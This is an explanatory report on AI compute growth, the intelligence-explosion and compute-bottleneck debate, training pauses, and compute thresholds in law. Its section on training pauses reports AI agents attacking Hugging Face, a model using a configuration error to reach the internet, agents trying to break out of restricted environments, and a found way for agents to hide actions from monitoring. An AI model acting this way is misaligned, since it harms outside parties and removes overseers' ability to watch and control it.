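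They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI would reach 50 percent reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. It would reach 80 percent reliability seven years later than without the slowdown.

The size of the delay depends on the strong assumption that better algorithms come from experiment compute alone and that extra researchers cannot replace it. Whitfill and colleagues also found that, when the algorithms stay the same, time horizons rise steadily with compute in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with some levelling off among the largest models. The calendar years are out of date because OpenAI has since raised its spending plans and recent estimates of the doubling time range from four to seven months, as Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence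 Explosion*.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027 for another reason. Much recent progress came from expanding reinforcement learning while it was still a small part of training. Ord thought in 2026 that developers could expand it about tenfold before it used as much compute as pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Any further expansion would require a larger total training budget. He allows that a new method could restart rapid scaling. It is too early to check his forecast.

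### Automated research will loosen the link to compute

A shortage of chips would matter less if AI systems could find better algorithms themselves. As they took over more research tasks, each improvement in algorithms would let the same chips run more or better automated researchers, which would find further improvements. New ideas also get harder to find, but if research effort grew faster than this difficulty, progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion.

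The main objection is that ideas need testing, and tests need chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) expresses the objection with a standard formula from economics:

speed of progress = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here K is compute and L is research labour, human or automated, with both set to 1 today. The parameter ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, progress can be at most 2^(−1/ρ) times as fast as today, however many researchers a company adds.

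| ρ | Maximum speed compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | No limit |

An estimate for American manufacturing corresponds to −0.4. Forethought doubts that factories are a good guide, and considers a maximum below 10 implausible for unlimited numbers of brilliant AI researchers. Such researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small ones. More efficient algorithms would also let each experiment use less compute. Forethought tentatively puts the chance of an explosion at 10 to 40 percent, defining an explosion as algorithmic progress within a year that is equivalent to at least 100,000 times more training compute, without new hardware.

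A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs matter, and that better algorithms do not make those any cheaper. Forethought replies that algorithms have kept improving even though the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. But individual developers may not have cut back on these experiments, which weakens the reply. A company that spends 100 times as much on its final run can also spend 100 times as much on tests, and so still run 500 of them at 0.1 percent of full size.

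In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer the title's question with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They examined how each company's ratio of research compute to staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff, which is above 1 when companies can easily replace one with the other and 0 when they cannot do so at all.

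Counting research compute directly gave an elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute of 2.58, so automated researchers could largely make up for missing chips. The elasticity was statistically indistinguishable from zero when compute was measured by how many near-frontier experiments it could support. Compute had become cheaper relative to wages, but experiments at the size of the latest models had become more expensive.

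The data are not sufficient to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of the compute in a company's training runs. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other development work in 2024 as on its final runs. A constant error in the assumed ratio would not affect the elasticity, but if the true ratio changed over the years, both results could be wrong.

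More recent work is just as divided. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, distinguishes capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) from efficiency (the research output it produces per unit of compute on those tasks). Tadepalli argues that both have to improve fast enough, because efficient AI with limited capability is held up by tasks that only people can do, while broadly capable but inefficient AI spreads a fixed amount of compute too thinly.

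Tadepalli measures capability and efficiency each as a return, which has to exceed 1 for an explosion. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and an explosion occurs in 49 percent of simulations. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. Explosions occur in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest improvement and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

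However, Tadepalli's model counts only the compute that runs the automated researchers and deliberately leaves out the compute for their experiments. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates that compute bottlenecks cut the returns to research to about a third, which puts them below 1. The same reduction would lower Tadepalli's efficiency return to about 0.36 and bring even the top of its 95 percent interval from 2.52 to below 1. The 49 percent is therefore better read as the chance of an explosion if experiments are not a bottleneck.

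Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration in AI progress would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capability made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers imply a gain of about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. The researchers stress that the calculation is rough, but they think the effect is getting stronger.

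They also expect temporary spurts of progress. An AI system may quickly improve one part of training and then have little left to improve. For example, if software runs a chip at half its possible speed, better software can at most double that speed.

Automated research could weaken the link between AI progress and compute without causing an intelligence explosion. If agents cut the share of wasted experiments from half to a quarter, a developer would get 50 percent more useful results from the same chips. AI research would remain just as industrial, because the agents run on chips too.

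### Training pauses

Safety decisions can also limit how much compute a company uses, even when it has the chips and the money. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal inference on these models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, teams of agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The Straits Times'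 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside evaluators had separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The evaluators had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

The pauses were too short to change a yearly trend. If compute quadruples every year, it grows by about 4 percent in 11 days. OpenAI's planned spending for 2026 comes to about $1.5 billion over 11 days, but customers continued to use much of that compute. New chips can also keep arriving while training is stopped, so a company may restart with more compute than it had.

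A longer pause would matter much more, especially to automated research. The September pause covered internal inference as well as training, so it also restricted the systems that would do such research. A company that relies more on agents with access to its computers has to stop more of its research when it cannot trust them.

### Forecasts and legal thresholds

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold each year, a run in mid-2030 will use about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If growth slows to twofold a year from mid-2028, that run will use 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about a sixth as much.

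The first forecast looks demanding when converted into money. At $2 per chip-hour in 2025, 35 percent utilisation and the same yearly improvement in chips as before, the larger run would cost roughly $350–700 billion, while OpenAI plans to spend about $856 billion on all its computing power and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. The smaller run would cost $55–110 billion, which is still enormous but more realistic for a company with such a plan.

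A forecaster also has to decide whether to extrapolate compute for final training runs or for development. GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, yet Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected spending on development compute at about $9 billion in 2025, up from $5 billion in 2024. Someone who looked only at final runs would have concluded that OpenAI was scaling back. Development compute is a better guide to a company's research effort, but outsiders usually learn about it late, if at all.

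The same problems affect laws that use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny, such as the EU's AI Act, which sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. A training run of that size costs about $16 million at the same price and utilisation, but would cost $2–4 million by 2030. A fixed threshold would then cover many developers that are far from the frontier.

Better algorithms could let a capable model stay well below the threshold. If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year, a model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 could be matched with less than 4 × 10²³ in 2026. A developer could also train a large model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and use it to write training data for a small one that takes 5 × 10²⁴. The small model would exceed the threshold only if the larger model's training compute counted too.

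Extra compute at the time of use makes training compute an even weaker guide to a model's performance, because the same trained model can perform much better for a customer who pays for longer reasoning. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that the era in which everyone had access to the same AI was over, and gave the example of an OpenAI subscription that cost ten times as much as the existing one.

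Training compute is still useful to regulators because a developer can calculate it before a run starts, while capabilities can't be tested until there is a model. It works best as a first filter that regulators update regularly. To judge what a model can do, regulators also need to test it with as much inference compute as a determined user could afford.
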